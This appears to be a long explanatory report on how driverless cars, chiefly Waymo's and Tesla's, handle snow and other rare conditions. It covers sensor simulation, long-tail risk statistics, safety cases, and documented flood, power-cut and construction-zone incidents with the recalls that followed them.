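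Chen told Hawkins that Waymo's existing system could handle black ice, citing freezing temperatures in Austin the previous winter. Frances Zhu, a researcher at the Colorado School of Mines, has called black ice "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors", according to Alaska News. Both can be right if the car detects the ice by sliding slightly and then recovers. This works on a straight, empty street at 20 mph, but at a junction the car may recover too late.

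The hardware may well be good enough for snow, but Waymo was still testing in it in late November 2026, according to *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Experts cited in *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) thought more training data and time could overcome the remaining problems.

### The camera-only alternative

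Tesla is betting that a camera-only system will make large robotaxi fleets more affordable, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). A larger fleet could also help with rare conditions, since more cars record more storms. People drive in snow using mainly their eyes, so camera images often contain enough information to drive. A camera-only car also avoids conflicts between different kinds of sensor.

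Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents those miles as clear evidence that safe driverless service at scale needs more than cameras. They are weak evidence about driving in snow. According to Alaska News, Waymo's published safety data run through June 2026 and include no snow. The miles were also driven in cars with lidar and radar, so they don't show how a camera-only car would have done.

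The physics better supports Waymo's position. Koopman told Hawkins that cameras would have a lot of trouble with blowing snow and that radar would really help. More recordings can teach a camera model to recognise a white van in poor contrast, but training can't help if slush on the lens completely hides the van.

Tesla's cost advantage may be shrinking. The analyst Sam Abuelsamid estimates that Waymo's sixth-generation system costs about half as much as its predecessor, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities*. Both companies' cars were on Detroit's streets by November 2026, so both approaches may eventually be tested in the same storms.

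### Adding flakes to a clear scan

Engineers can take a lidar scan from a sunny day and calculate how snowfall would have changed it, rather than wait for a storm. A program scatters virtual flakes along each laser beam and compares the echo from each flake with the echo from the object behind it. It then weakens or deletes the object's point, and adds a false point where a flake's echo is stronger.

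Suppose an object fills the beam at distance $R$, while a flake at distance $r$ blocks a fraction $f$ of the beam. If both reflect light equally well and the snowy air weakens light at a rate $\alpha$ per metre, the ratio of their echoes is

$$\frac{P_{\text{flake}}}{P_{\text{object}}} = f\left(\frac{R}{r}\right)^2 e^{2\alpha(R-r)}.$$

With $f$ = 0.5%, $r$ = 5 m and $\alpha$ = 0.01, the flake's echo is about 13 times as strong as the echo from a car 100 m away, and a lidar that reports only the strongest echo loses that point on the car. If the car is 25 m away, the flake's echo is about a fifth as strong as the car's, and the lidar keeps the point. A realistic simulation therefore has to delete many more points on distant objects than on near ones, which scattering random noise over the scan would not do.

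The simulated snowy scans keep the labels from the original scan, so they don't need to be labeled by hand. The program can also add light or heavy snowfall to the same street, which shows how much falling snow alone affects the model.

But adding flakes covers only the first row of the table above. The simulated street still has bare asphalt, visible kerbs and clean cars. In Yang and Bos's Michigan recordings, settled snow appeared to make cars easier for lidar to detect, so adding flakes to scans of clean cars can make the simulated cars too hard to detect and other parts of the task too easy.

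In the earlier tests on real snow, simply withholding echo intensity raised MinkNet's score to 32.1. Any such simulation can be judged against those tests, and a snow simulator that raised the score only to 30 would do worse than withholding intensity.

### Generating whole streets

Generative models can change everything in the scene at once. Khurram and colleagues describe WEDGE, a dataset of extreme-weather images that Marathe and colleagues created with a vision-language model. Detectors trained further on these images did better on DAWN, a set of real bad-weather photographs, including on types of object that appear rarely. Training on generated weather can therefore help detectors in real weather, at least in single images, though this doesn't show that a car would brake in time.

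In February 2026, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, which generates simulated streets that the car can drive through. It is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it could depict events that Waymo's fleet had never recorded. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a text prompt, move other road users, or send the simulated car along a different route.

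Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a street full of palm trees in a tropical city, "strangely covered in snow". The second is almost exactly the warm-city case. The announcement shows what the model can generate but includes no measurement of how much training in these scenes improves driving on real snow.

Genie 3 probably learned what snow looks like from many videos, but ordinary videos contain no lidar data. Waymo's own recordings have to supply the link between snowy images and lidar scans, and they contain little snow. The generated scans could therefore look convincing but contain too few false echoes or put them at the wrong distances. Waymo could check this by comparing generated and real scans at the same snowfall rate.

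Grip is harder to check, because a picture of packed snow doesn't show its friction coefficient. If the simulator shows snow but calculates braking as if the road were dry, the simulated car stops in less than a third of the distance a real car would need. Training in that simulator would teach the planner to brake too late. The simulator needs a separate, accurate model of the tyres and road, however realistic its images are.

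Generative models can also invent small details and don't yet reproduce real streets exactly, so engineers have to check what a car learns in simulation against road data (Hoodline, 2026). Newer models may be more accurate. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*, the successor to Genie 3, uses another model to base its simulations on how the real world looks and behaves.

Waymo can reduce how much of a simulated scene is invented by starting from real footage. Its World Model can convert an ordinary dashcam video, including one from Norway, into simulated camera and lidar data. Waymo says this is the most realistic of its methods because the scene comes from an actual drive.

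### Adapting without labelled snow

A company may have snowy recordings but not the time to label them. It can have its existing model label them, keep the labels with the highest confidence scores, and retrain the model on those. Khurram and colleagues describe work by Hegde and colleagues that uses such pseudo-labels to adapt a lidar detector to bad weather. But if the model gives a wrong label a high score, such as labelling a snowbank as a car, retraining reinforces the mistake.

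PØDA, a method by Fahes and colleagues, needs no images of the new weather at all, only a description such as "sandstorm". It relies on a vision-language model that represents images and sentences as vectors in the same space. The method alters the features of a clear-weather image so that their vector $e$ moves towards the vector $t$ of the description, typically by reducing

$$1 - \frac{e \cdot t}{\lVert e\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}.$$

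This is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction. Engineers then train the recognition model on the altered features with the original labels, since changing the weather doesn't change which pixels belong to a pedestrian.

In the warm city, the method would need only the phrase "driving in snow" to start. However, it works only if the vision-language model has already learned what the described scene looks like. There are millions of captioned pictures of snow, but probably few of "dried road brine that resembles lane paint". The method also can't show the recognition model where a kerb lies beneath a drift, because the altered features still come from a street with a visible kerb.

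Khurram and colleagues apply adaptation to driving decisions. Their system gives a language model a record of its earlier actions and their scores, which it uses to choose the next one. The model's weights don't change, so it can adapt during a drive. In principle, a car that slides at one junction could brake earlier at the next. The researchers report that, in a simulator with weather ranging from clear to severe, the system drove more safely, efficiently and comfortably than earlier prompting methods did.

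This result doesn't measure any gain on real snow. The language model received an accurate description of the weather and scored its own decisions. On a real street, if it mistakes a snowy road for a wet one, it might give its braking a good score when the car avoided a collision only because nobody was in the way. It has also almost certainly learned from text about winter driving, so snow is new to it only in a limited sense.

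### Does variety help with conditions nobody chose?

The main objection to relying on these methods is that someone has to think of snow first. They can prepare a car for known unknowns but may do nothing for unknown unknowns. Waymo's own example is the rare snowfall in New Orleans in the winter of 2024–25, which it later recreated in simulation. That should help with the next such storm, but the example came after a real storm had shown that snow there was possible.

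Being able to simulate a hazard doesn't mean a company's cars can handle it. Waymo's February announcement included a simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac. In May, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after some of them drove into flooded roads in Texas, according to the Los Angeles Times. One demonstration scene doesn't mean that Waymo had trained the cars thoroughly on floods, so the recall isn't a fair test of simulation.

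Simulation can also produce situations nobody wrote down, though it is most likely to find new combinations of things it can already generate. In closed-loop simulation, other road users react to the car, so a small change in its braking can lead to a near miss that no engineer planned. Waymo also uses an automated "Critic" to look for bad driving in both simulated and real trips. Such a program could flag a car for leaving its lane without having a category for brine. But if the simulator never produces brine streaks, it cannot show a simulated car following one.

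The broader reply is that a model with enough varied experience learns what a road or a pedestrian is, rather than what each looks like in one kind of weather. If so, it should also do better in conditions that nobody selected for training. The evidence for this is encouraging but thin:

- Without any snow data, Yang, Hu and colleagues' changes to MinkNet closed about 39% of the gap in real snow between it and the "Oracle" model, which had apparently trained on real bad-weather scans. However, the researchers designed the changes with bad weather in mind.
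- General-purpose vision-language models recognised many of Ünal and colleagues' 232 road and weather concepts without training for that task. This supports broad training, but pictures of most of those concepts are common online.
- Hein and colleagues' training on random noise did little to curb a network's confidence on unfamiliar photographs that resembled its training data. Variety of the wrong kind may therefore not help where it is most needed.

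Recordings of real driving capture conditions that nobody planned to record, an advantage these experiments don't measure. A company that goes to Minneapolis to record snow will also record brine, salt-covered cameras and snowploughs. If a trained driver ignores the brine streaks and stays in the lane, a planner that learns from that driver has an example of the right response, even if no engineer has noticed the brine. But an annotator in the warm city can undo this benefit by marking the streaks as lane lines.

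A 2022 study cited by Alaska News found that car exhaust condensing in cold air can create "ghost" objects in lidar data. An engineer in Phoenix might not think to simulate this, but a test car waiting in traffic in Fairbanks could record it on its first morning. PhillyVoice (2026) reports that Waymo's winter tests have also drawn attention to less dangerous problems, such as snowbanks where passengers want to get out.

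A developer could measure how much varied training helps by leaving one condition out of it. It could train one model on clear weather, another on clear weather and rain, and a third on clear weather, rain, fog and dust, using the same number of examples each time, and then test all three on real snow. If the errors that matter for safety fall steadily as the training becomes more varied, the developer has grounds to expect some benefit in conditions it hasn't thought of. It would need to repeat the test leaving out other conditions, such as freezing rain, because snow might resemble fog. *Creating an all-weather Driver* reports miles, test sites and methods, but no result of this kind.

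## Assuming that new conditions will keep appearing

Training a car on snow prepares it for one more condition but doesn't show how many others remain. Koopman thinks the number is infinite for practical purposes. He writes that even catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable is "easily a decade away", if developers can do it at all. On this view, a company should still train its cars on snow, but when running its service it should assume they will soon meet another condition they weren't trained on.

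### Two lists with the same total rate

A distribution has a heavy tail when its rare events are so numerous that together they make up much of the total, although each one is very unlikely. Koopman (2018) showed why this matters with two examples in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once in a million miles on average, but the surprises are of 100 kinds in one example and 100,000 much rarer kinds in the other. The company drives a billion test miles and fixes every problem it finds.

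If a car meets a given kind of surprise once every $m$ miles on average, the chance that it still hasn't met that kind after $T$ miles is

$$P(\text{unseen}) = e^{-T/m}.$$

The table works out the consequences for both lists.

| | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Average miles between meetings with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises during a billion test miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
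| Kinds met at least once | Almost certainly all 100 | About 995 |
| Kinds met exactly once | Almost certainly none | About 990 |
| Miles between surprises before the fixes | 1 million | 1 million |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | About 22 billion | 1.01 million |

The engineers see about the same number of surprises in both cases. With the short list, their repairs remove nearly all the danger. With the long list, the repairs remove 1% of it, because the engineers have repaired 995 kinds of surprise and about 99,000 are left. Halving the rate of surprises on the long list would take about 69 billion miles of driving, roughly 255 times the 271.3 million driverless miles Waymo had recorded by the end of June 2026.

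In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman calls the usual method "drive/fail/fix" and warns that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety that way.

Ordinary things combine in many ways, which is one reason to expect a heavy tail. Koopman gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A training set can contain thousands of people, poles and stop signs without an example of this difference. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) likewise hold, in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, that one can always find a new type of scenario in the real world.

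### How many problems does one fix solve?

The two lists are illustrations, and nobody has measured which one real roads resemble more. Koopman's slide on the subject is headed "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) says that people often discuss the long tail without defining it or analysing its properties. It attributes the difficulty to the rarity of events that threaten safety and to the many ways driving environments vary at once.

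The calculation also assumes that each fix solves only one kind of problem. Suppose instead that each fix also solves 99 related kinds, as training on brine might help with chalk marks and spilled paint. The 100,000 kinds then act as 1,000 groups, each of which the car meets once in a billion miles. After a billion test miles, the company has found and fixed about 63% of the groups, and the car goes 2.7 million miles between surprises. If each fix covers 1,000 kinds, the long list gives the same results as the short one.

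So a lot depends on how much learning from one surprise helps with others. The forum post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* claims that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails, which is too strong if fixes generalise well. Fixes can also do less than the calculation assumes. Koopman reports that retraining sometimes fails to correct a known problem. He suspects this is because it is hard to tell which new examples will change an unwanted behaviour in a model that learns the whole driving task at once.

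Many of the remaining surprises may also be harmless, like the snowman on the lawn. Abrecht and colleagues accept that the conditions inside an ODD may have a heavy tail, but they note that a rare case isn't necessarily difficult, even for a network that wasn't exposed to it during development.

### Estimating the rate of new surprises

A company can estimate how often new kinds of surprise will appear without knowing what they are. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Someone repeatedly draws a ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The problem is to estimate the chance that the next ball has a colour not yet drawn.

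I. J. Good and Alan Turing found that the answer depends on the colours drawn exactly once. If $\Phi_1$ is the number of such colours after $n$ draws, the estimated chance of a new one is

$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}.$$

Each mile a car drives is a draw from the conditions it could meet. Suppose a company logs its fleet's surprises over 1,000,000 miles, and 40 kinds appear exactly once. The chance of meeting a new kind on the next mile is about 40 in 1,000,000, so the company should expect one about every 25,000 miles.

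This works because any one of the million miles could have come last. That mile would have brought a new kind of surprise only if the kind appeared on no other mile, which is true of exactly 40 miles. If the next mile is like the others, its chance of bringing a new kind is about 40 in a million. The count of 40 could easily have been 13 higher or lower by luck, so a fair range is one new kind every 19,000 to 37,000 miles.

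The method can distinguish Koopman's two lists. After a billion miles on the long list, the log contains about 990 kinds met exactly once, so the estimate is one new kind per 1.01 million miles, which is correct. With the short list, the log contains almost no kinds met only once, so the estimated rate of new kinds is close to zero. A developer has reason to think that drive/fail/fix is working if the log consists mostly of repeats, but it isn't working if nearly every entry is still new after hundreds of millions of miles.

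A machine-learning system may need to meet a condition more than once to learn it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to conditions that a system has met fewer than a required number of times. Suppose the same fleet also met 15 kinds of condition exactly twice, and its engineers want at least two examples of each kind. The estimated chance of meeting a kind with too few examples is $(40 + 2 \times 15)/1{,}000{,}000$ per mile, or about once every 14,000 miles.

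Another approach follows the rate of discovery over time. JHP (2025), a German reliability consultancy, treats each new driving scenario in a recording campaign as an event and fits a curve called the Crow-AMSAA model. In its usual form, the expected number of kinds found after $t$ miles is

$$N(t) = \lambda t^{\beta},$$

and the current rate of discovery is $\beta N(t)/t$. If a fleet has found 80 kinds in a million miles and $\beta$ is 0.5, it is finding a new kind every 25,000 miles, and it needs four times as many miles in total to halve that rate. If $\beta$ is 0.9, it needs about 1,000 times as many. JHP presents the method as a way to put a number on SOTIF's unknown risk, though a low rate of new scenarios doesn't show how dangerous the next one will be.

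All these estimates depend on an accurate log of surprises. Koopman's *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) says that infrequent surprises predict infrequent surprises in the near future, "assuming you're really looking". If a car follows a brine streak for ten metres, drifts back and raises no alarm, the log may not record it. The engineers also have to decide what counts as a separate kind of surprise. If they file brine, chalk and tar seams together as "lane errors", they will have fewer kinds seen only once, and the estimate will fall even though the car has not improved.

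### What a record without deaths can prove

Safety claims usually concern harm rather than surprise, and the worst harm is too rare to measure quickly. If a car causes deaths at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting this to 5% gives $\lambda n \approx 3$. A record of no deaths in $n$ miles therefore supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that the rate is below

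$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In the United States, about 1.2 people die in traffic per 100 million miles driven. To show that a self-driving car does no worse, a company must drive it $3/(1.2 \times 10^{-8})$, or 250 million, miles without a death. JHP gives a more general formula that allows for failures, and with one death the distance rises to about 395 million miles.

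RAND, a US research institute, estimated that the fleets of the time would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles, and concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Waymo's fleet has since passed 250 million miles, but the simple rule applies only if there were no deaths in those miles, and Waymo's public tables combine deaths with serious injuries.

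Proof about common crashes requires far fewer miles of driving. JHP says that many of its project partners first thought proof from road driving was practically impossible. It says its work partly refuted this for city driving, because people crash quite often there.

### Why neither estimate covers the first snowfall

The rule of three and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that future miles will resemble past ones. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) formally states the Good–Turing assumption that samples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. Miles driven aren't independent, because cars in the same city drive in the same weather on the same day.

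A fleet that drives two million miles a week in one warm city reaches 250 million miles in 125 weeks, but it samples only 875 days of weather. If it didn't snow on any of those days, the snow rate could still be as high as 3 days in 875 by the rule of three, which is more than one snow day a year.

The record also contains no evidence about the car's safety in snow. Suppose its death rate is 1.2 per 100 million miles on clear roads and 100 times as high in snow. If the company moves the car to a city where a tenth of its miles are snowy, the overall rate rises to about 13 per 100 million miles. A record of 250 million clear miles fits this possibility just as well as it fits a car that is perfectly safe in snow.

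Good–Turing fails in the same way, because an estimate based on summer driving can be accurate for summer but doesn't apply to snow. If the estimate is one new kind of condition per 25,000 miles, a fleet of 200 cars that each drive 100 miles a day should meet less than one new kind a day. On the first snowy morning, a single car could meet lidar clutter, hidden lane lines and a snowbank on one street.

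One remedy is to let the failure rate vary with driving conditions instead of using a single rate. Popov's *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* does this with a statistical model in which the probability of a catastrophic failure per mile depends on those conditions. Separate rates are less convenient than one overall figure, but they accurately reflect what engineers know. Unless the engineers assume that the rates for snow and dry roads are linked, the rate for snow stays highly uncertain until the car has driven in snow.

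### Preparing for surprises

If new conditions will keep appearing, safety depends on how the car and the company respond to them. In a NASA talk, Koopman proposes splitting the software into a "doer" and a "checker". The doer can be a learned model that nobody fully trusts. The checker is simple, conventional software that restricts the car to a deliberately cautious set of safe actions. For instance, it might forbid the car from going too fast to stop within the distance it can see is clear, whether the obstacle is a truck, a snowbank or something the car has no category for.

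A checker that assumes dry-asphalt grip will still approve speeds too high for packed snow. Koopman's diagram of how to validate each part of a self-driving system has three question marks next to the machine-learning part.

Koopman's 2026 essay relies more on remote assistants and lists four things that have to go right. The car must know when to ask for help, the assistant must understand the scene, and there must be enough time and control to resolve the problem. The company must also guard against the assistant's mistakes, since a car that can't tell the colour of a traffic light can't correct an assistant who gets it wrong. Understanding a scene can take tens of seconds, and a car at 40 mph travels almost 600 feet in ten seconds, so remote help suits a car that has already slowed or stopped. Koopman also warns that many cars can need help at once, for example in a power cut. A first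 snowfall would presumably have the same effect.

He wants the company to fix each new problem the first time it appears, even if nobody was hurt. A car that crosses into an empty oncoming lane has shown the same fault as one that causes a head-on crash. Logging each case moves a hazard from SOTIF's unknown area to its known area.

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) argue that industry safety standards focus too much on hazards that somebody has specifically identified, which is a poor fit for a driverless car in an open world. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, addresses part of this problem. It is based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), the standard requires companies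 to keep testing that argument against fleet data and to act when the data contradict it.

The measurements for this are called safety performance indicators, or SPIs. Each one is most useful when it tests a particular claim. A company in the warm city might use these, with illustrative limits:

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Limit that triggers action |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars stay off snow-covered roads | Driverless trips that met snow on the road, according to a later review of recordings | One trip |
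| The monitor warns before the road gets slippery | Slides with no earlier alarm | One per 100,000 miles |
| Unfamiliar conditions are now rare | New kinds of surprise in the log | One per 25,000 miles |

The third indicator can respond to brine even though its definition doesn't mention brine, as long as someone notices the car's behaviour. *Towards an Argument Pattern* examines whether a chosen set of indicators covers the safety case well enough, and how anyone could check that. A claim with no indicator can become false without anyone noticing. SOTIF also calls for field monitoring after release, so a maker can't treat its hazard analysis as finished at launch.

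Fleet data arrive only after the cars are on the road, and Koopman points out that aviation would never have become so safe by waiting for planes to crash. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes the tools SOTIF offers for anticipating problems. Engineers can start from a list of scenario factors or use a cause tree to work backwards from a failure. The standard recommends exploratory methods, such as system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), when engineers don't understand well enough how the system interacts with its surroundings.

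In STPA, engineers go through each command the system can give and ask how it could be dangerous, for instance if it came too late, lasted too long or came when it shouldn't. The command "steer to follow the lane line" is dangerous if the line isn't a lane line, so engineers would then ask what else on a road is long, pale and parallel to traffic. A team that has never heard of brine might still think of chalk, tar seams or spilled paint, and add a check that protects against all of them. This is the best chance of dealing with brine before a car follows it, though it works only for dangers that engineers can infer from commands they already know about.

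### Low crash rates despite continuing surprises

Developers can reply that a car that sometimes meets surprises is acceptable if it hurts fewer people than human drivers do, and Waymo's crash record is strong. Suppose its cars met a new kind of surprise every 25,000 miles, or 40 per million miles. If one in 1,000 of these injured someone, surprises would cause 0.04 injury crashes per million miles. That would be a small share of the total, since Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes of all kinds per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. But if one in ten injured someone, surprises alone would cause 4 injury crashes per million miles, more than the human benchmark.

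Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 271.3 million driverless miles, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The company calculated these figures itself but publishes the underlying data. Waymo researchers' peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers an earlier 56.7 million miles. It found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

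The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. For *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the report of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

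But nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside, which reduces injuries without making the driving any better. The study is also too small to show whether Waymo cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo had none in its 50 million miles, but at the human rate in the study (4,895 in 222 billion miles), it would have had only about 1.1. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over that distance.

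These totals provide little evidence about snow. Neither Waymo's data nor the human benchmark includes it, because Waymo's current cities, according to the company, "do not have appreciable snow fall". Of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 62 happened on dry roads and two on wet ones. They caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo operates in the future. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president says the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

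In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats a net reduction in harm as only the starting point. In another paper, Koopman and Widen propose several criteria that a car must meet at the same time. For example, it should cause less harm than human drivers under comparable conditions, and it should not shift risk onto vulnerable people. Under the first criterion, millions of safe miles in Phoenix can't offset a poor record on snowy streets in Denver. The car's record there would have to be compared with that of people driving in the same snow, who also crash more than usual.

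Waymo has opened its service in Denver. Scott Moura, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the low rate of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists the most promising result so far. He told KUNC's *Waymo has arrived in Denver* "we'll see" when asked whether the cars will also be safer in Denver's bad weather and around its road construction.

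## What driverless fleets did in floods, ice and a power cut

Waymo's crash totals don't cover snow, but its cars have faced other difficult conditions, including floods, a power cut and closed freeway lanes. In each case, a car had to notice the problem, respond correctly and end up somewhere safe, and it could fail at any step. Nearly all the detailed public cases involve Waymo, partly because of the size of its fleet, so the shortage of cases from other companies doesn't mean their cars do better.

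### The San Antonio flood

On 20 April 2026, during heavy rain in San Antonio, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and drove on at reduced speed, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The flood then washed the car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

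So the car noticed the danger and responded wrongly. Slowing down is sensible for a large puddle, but it does little in deep water. A car with a watertight floor begins to float when it displaces its own weight in water, which happens when the water above its underside reaches a depth of

$$d = \frac{m}{\rho A},$$

where $m$ is the car's mass, $\rho$ is the density of water and $A$ is the area of the car's underside. For a car of 2,200 kg with an underside of 8 m², $d$ is about 28 cm. At 20 cm, the tyres already carry only about a quarter of the car's weight. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, they can resist a sideways push of about 2,900 newtons. A current of 2 m/s, a brisk walking pace, pushes on the side of such a car with roughly 3,200 newtons, so it would start to slide. None of these figures depends on how slowly the car entered the water.

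Waymo described the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop for such water on "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the software responded differently on slower streets. The planner may have given too much weight to the risk that stopping in a fast lane would cause a crash from behind. This is a guess, since the space for the cause in the filing is blank.

Waymo's engineers knew about floods, and had built software that could detect flood water and simulated a flooded cul-de-sac. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio earlier in April, Texas Public Radio reported. But the engineers apparently hadn't recognised how the planner would respond to a flood on a faster road. For the vehicle, the flood was what Madala and Do call an unknown known, because the car had the right information but didn't act on it.

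Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, all of which it owned. This kind of recall doesn't require taking cars to a workshop. On the day of the accident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to bar its cars from more of the times and places where they might meet a flooded, higher-speed road. The restriction didn't change what a car would do if it reached deep water anyway. Waymo's Safety Board decided on the recall four days after the accident. In a letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

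### A flood that came before the alert

On 20 May, a month after Waymo tightened its limits, another empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road in Atlanta and got stuck. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage of a car in Atlanta with water almost up to its headlights. Waymo uses National Weather Service alerts to plan for floods, but the car reached the water before there was any flash flood alert, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026).

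The limit was in force, but the alert that would have triggered it came too late. If a fleet needs 45 minutes to clear the streets, an alert has to come at least 45 minutes before the flood. Otherwise the cars still on the road depend on their own detection and planning, which Waymo was still trying to improve. Claims Journal doesn't report whether the Atlanta car detected the water, so the car may have missed it or, like the San Antonio car, detected it and driven in.

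Waymo paused service in several cities that month. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* names Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, while Semafor counts six cities.

Flooding affected Waymo's fleet again on 18 November, this time in San Francisco. CBS News reported that one car temporarily blocked a flooded intersection beside the Panhandle, a strip of parkland, and another sat disabled in a flooded part of Bayshore Boulevard. The Waymo app showed a pause in service from about 11 a.m. Both cars ended up blocking traffic, but they may have detected the water and stopped on purpose, which would be a better response than in San Antonio, or the water may have disabled them.

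Five days later, at 4 a.m. on 23 November, Waymo paused its Bay Area service because forecasters expected storms and flooding that week. The company said it wanted to keep roads clear for first responders and emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times. Pausing on a forecast avoids the delay that caught the Atlanta car, but it means more lost service. If a city has 40 days a year with heavy rain in the forecast and its streets flood on four of them, pausing on all 40 gives up 11% of the year's service. An early pause is therefore much easier to justify for rare snow in a warm city than for rain.

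### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Fortune (2025) reported that others stopped at intersections or in the middle of them. One resident saw five Waymos crowding the intersection outside his home.

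Waymo's cars detected that the traffic lights were out and had a reasonable rule for crossing. But a car sometimes sends a request for a remote assistant to confirm its choice before it crosses. With so many lights out at once, these requests piled up, and Waymo acknowledged that delayed answers had added to the congestion in some cases.

A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose ten assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If cars send 24 requests a minute, the backlog grows by four a minute. After half an hour, 120 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach an assistant. The backlog can then grow faster, because a stopped car blocks other robotaxis, which may also ask for help.

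Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, noticed in images from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that the company may need to free particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car separately. Before Waymo's explanation appeared, he had considered three possible causes: a poorly managed queue, a wireless network outage caused by the power cut, or cars rejecting everything the assistants proposed. Waymo's account supports the first, but the other two could still happen in a bigger emergency.

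Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. Waymo paused service that evening, told its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to depots in waves.

Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. This should shorten the queue, but it may also remove some human checks when junctions are unusually confusing. The change is an improvement only if most of those checks were unnecessary.

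### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones in 2026, even though these zones are common and road crews mark them with signs and cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reviewed one event from 11 April and five from 19 April in which its cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs in Phoenix and drove past them into planned construction zones.

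On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo blamed a failure to recognise the construction zone, a planner that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* includes passenger Elliot Slade's account of a ride through a construction zone that month, in which his car sped up and police chased it.

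Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events, then recalled 3,871 vehicles. Between 16 and 29 June, it installed new software that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made a car slow down if it might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

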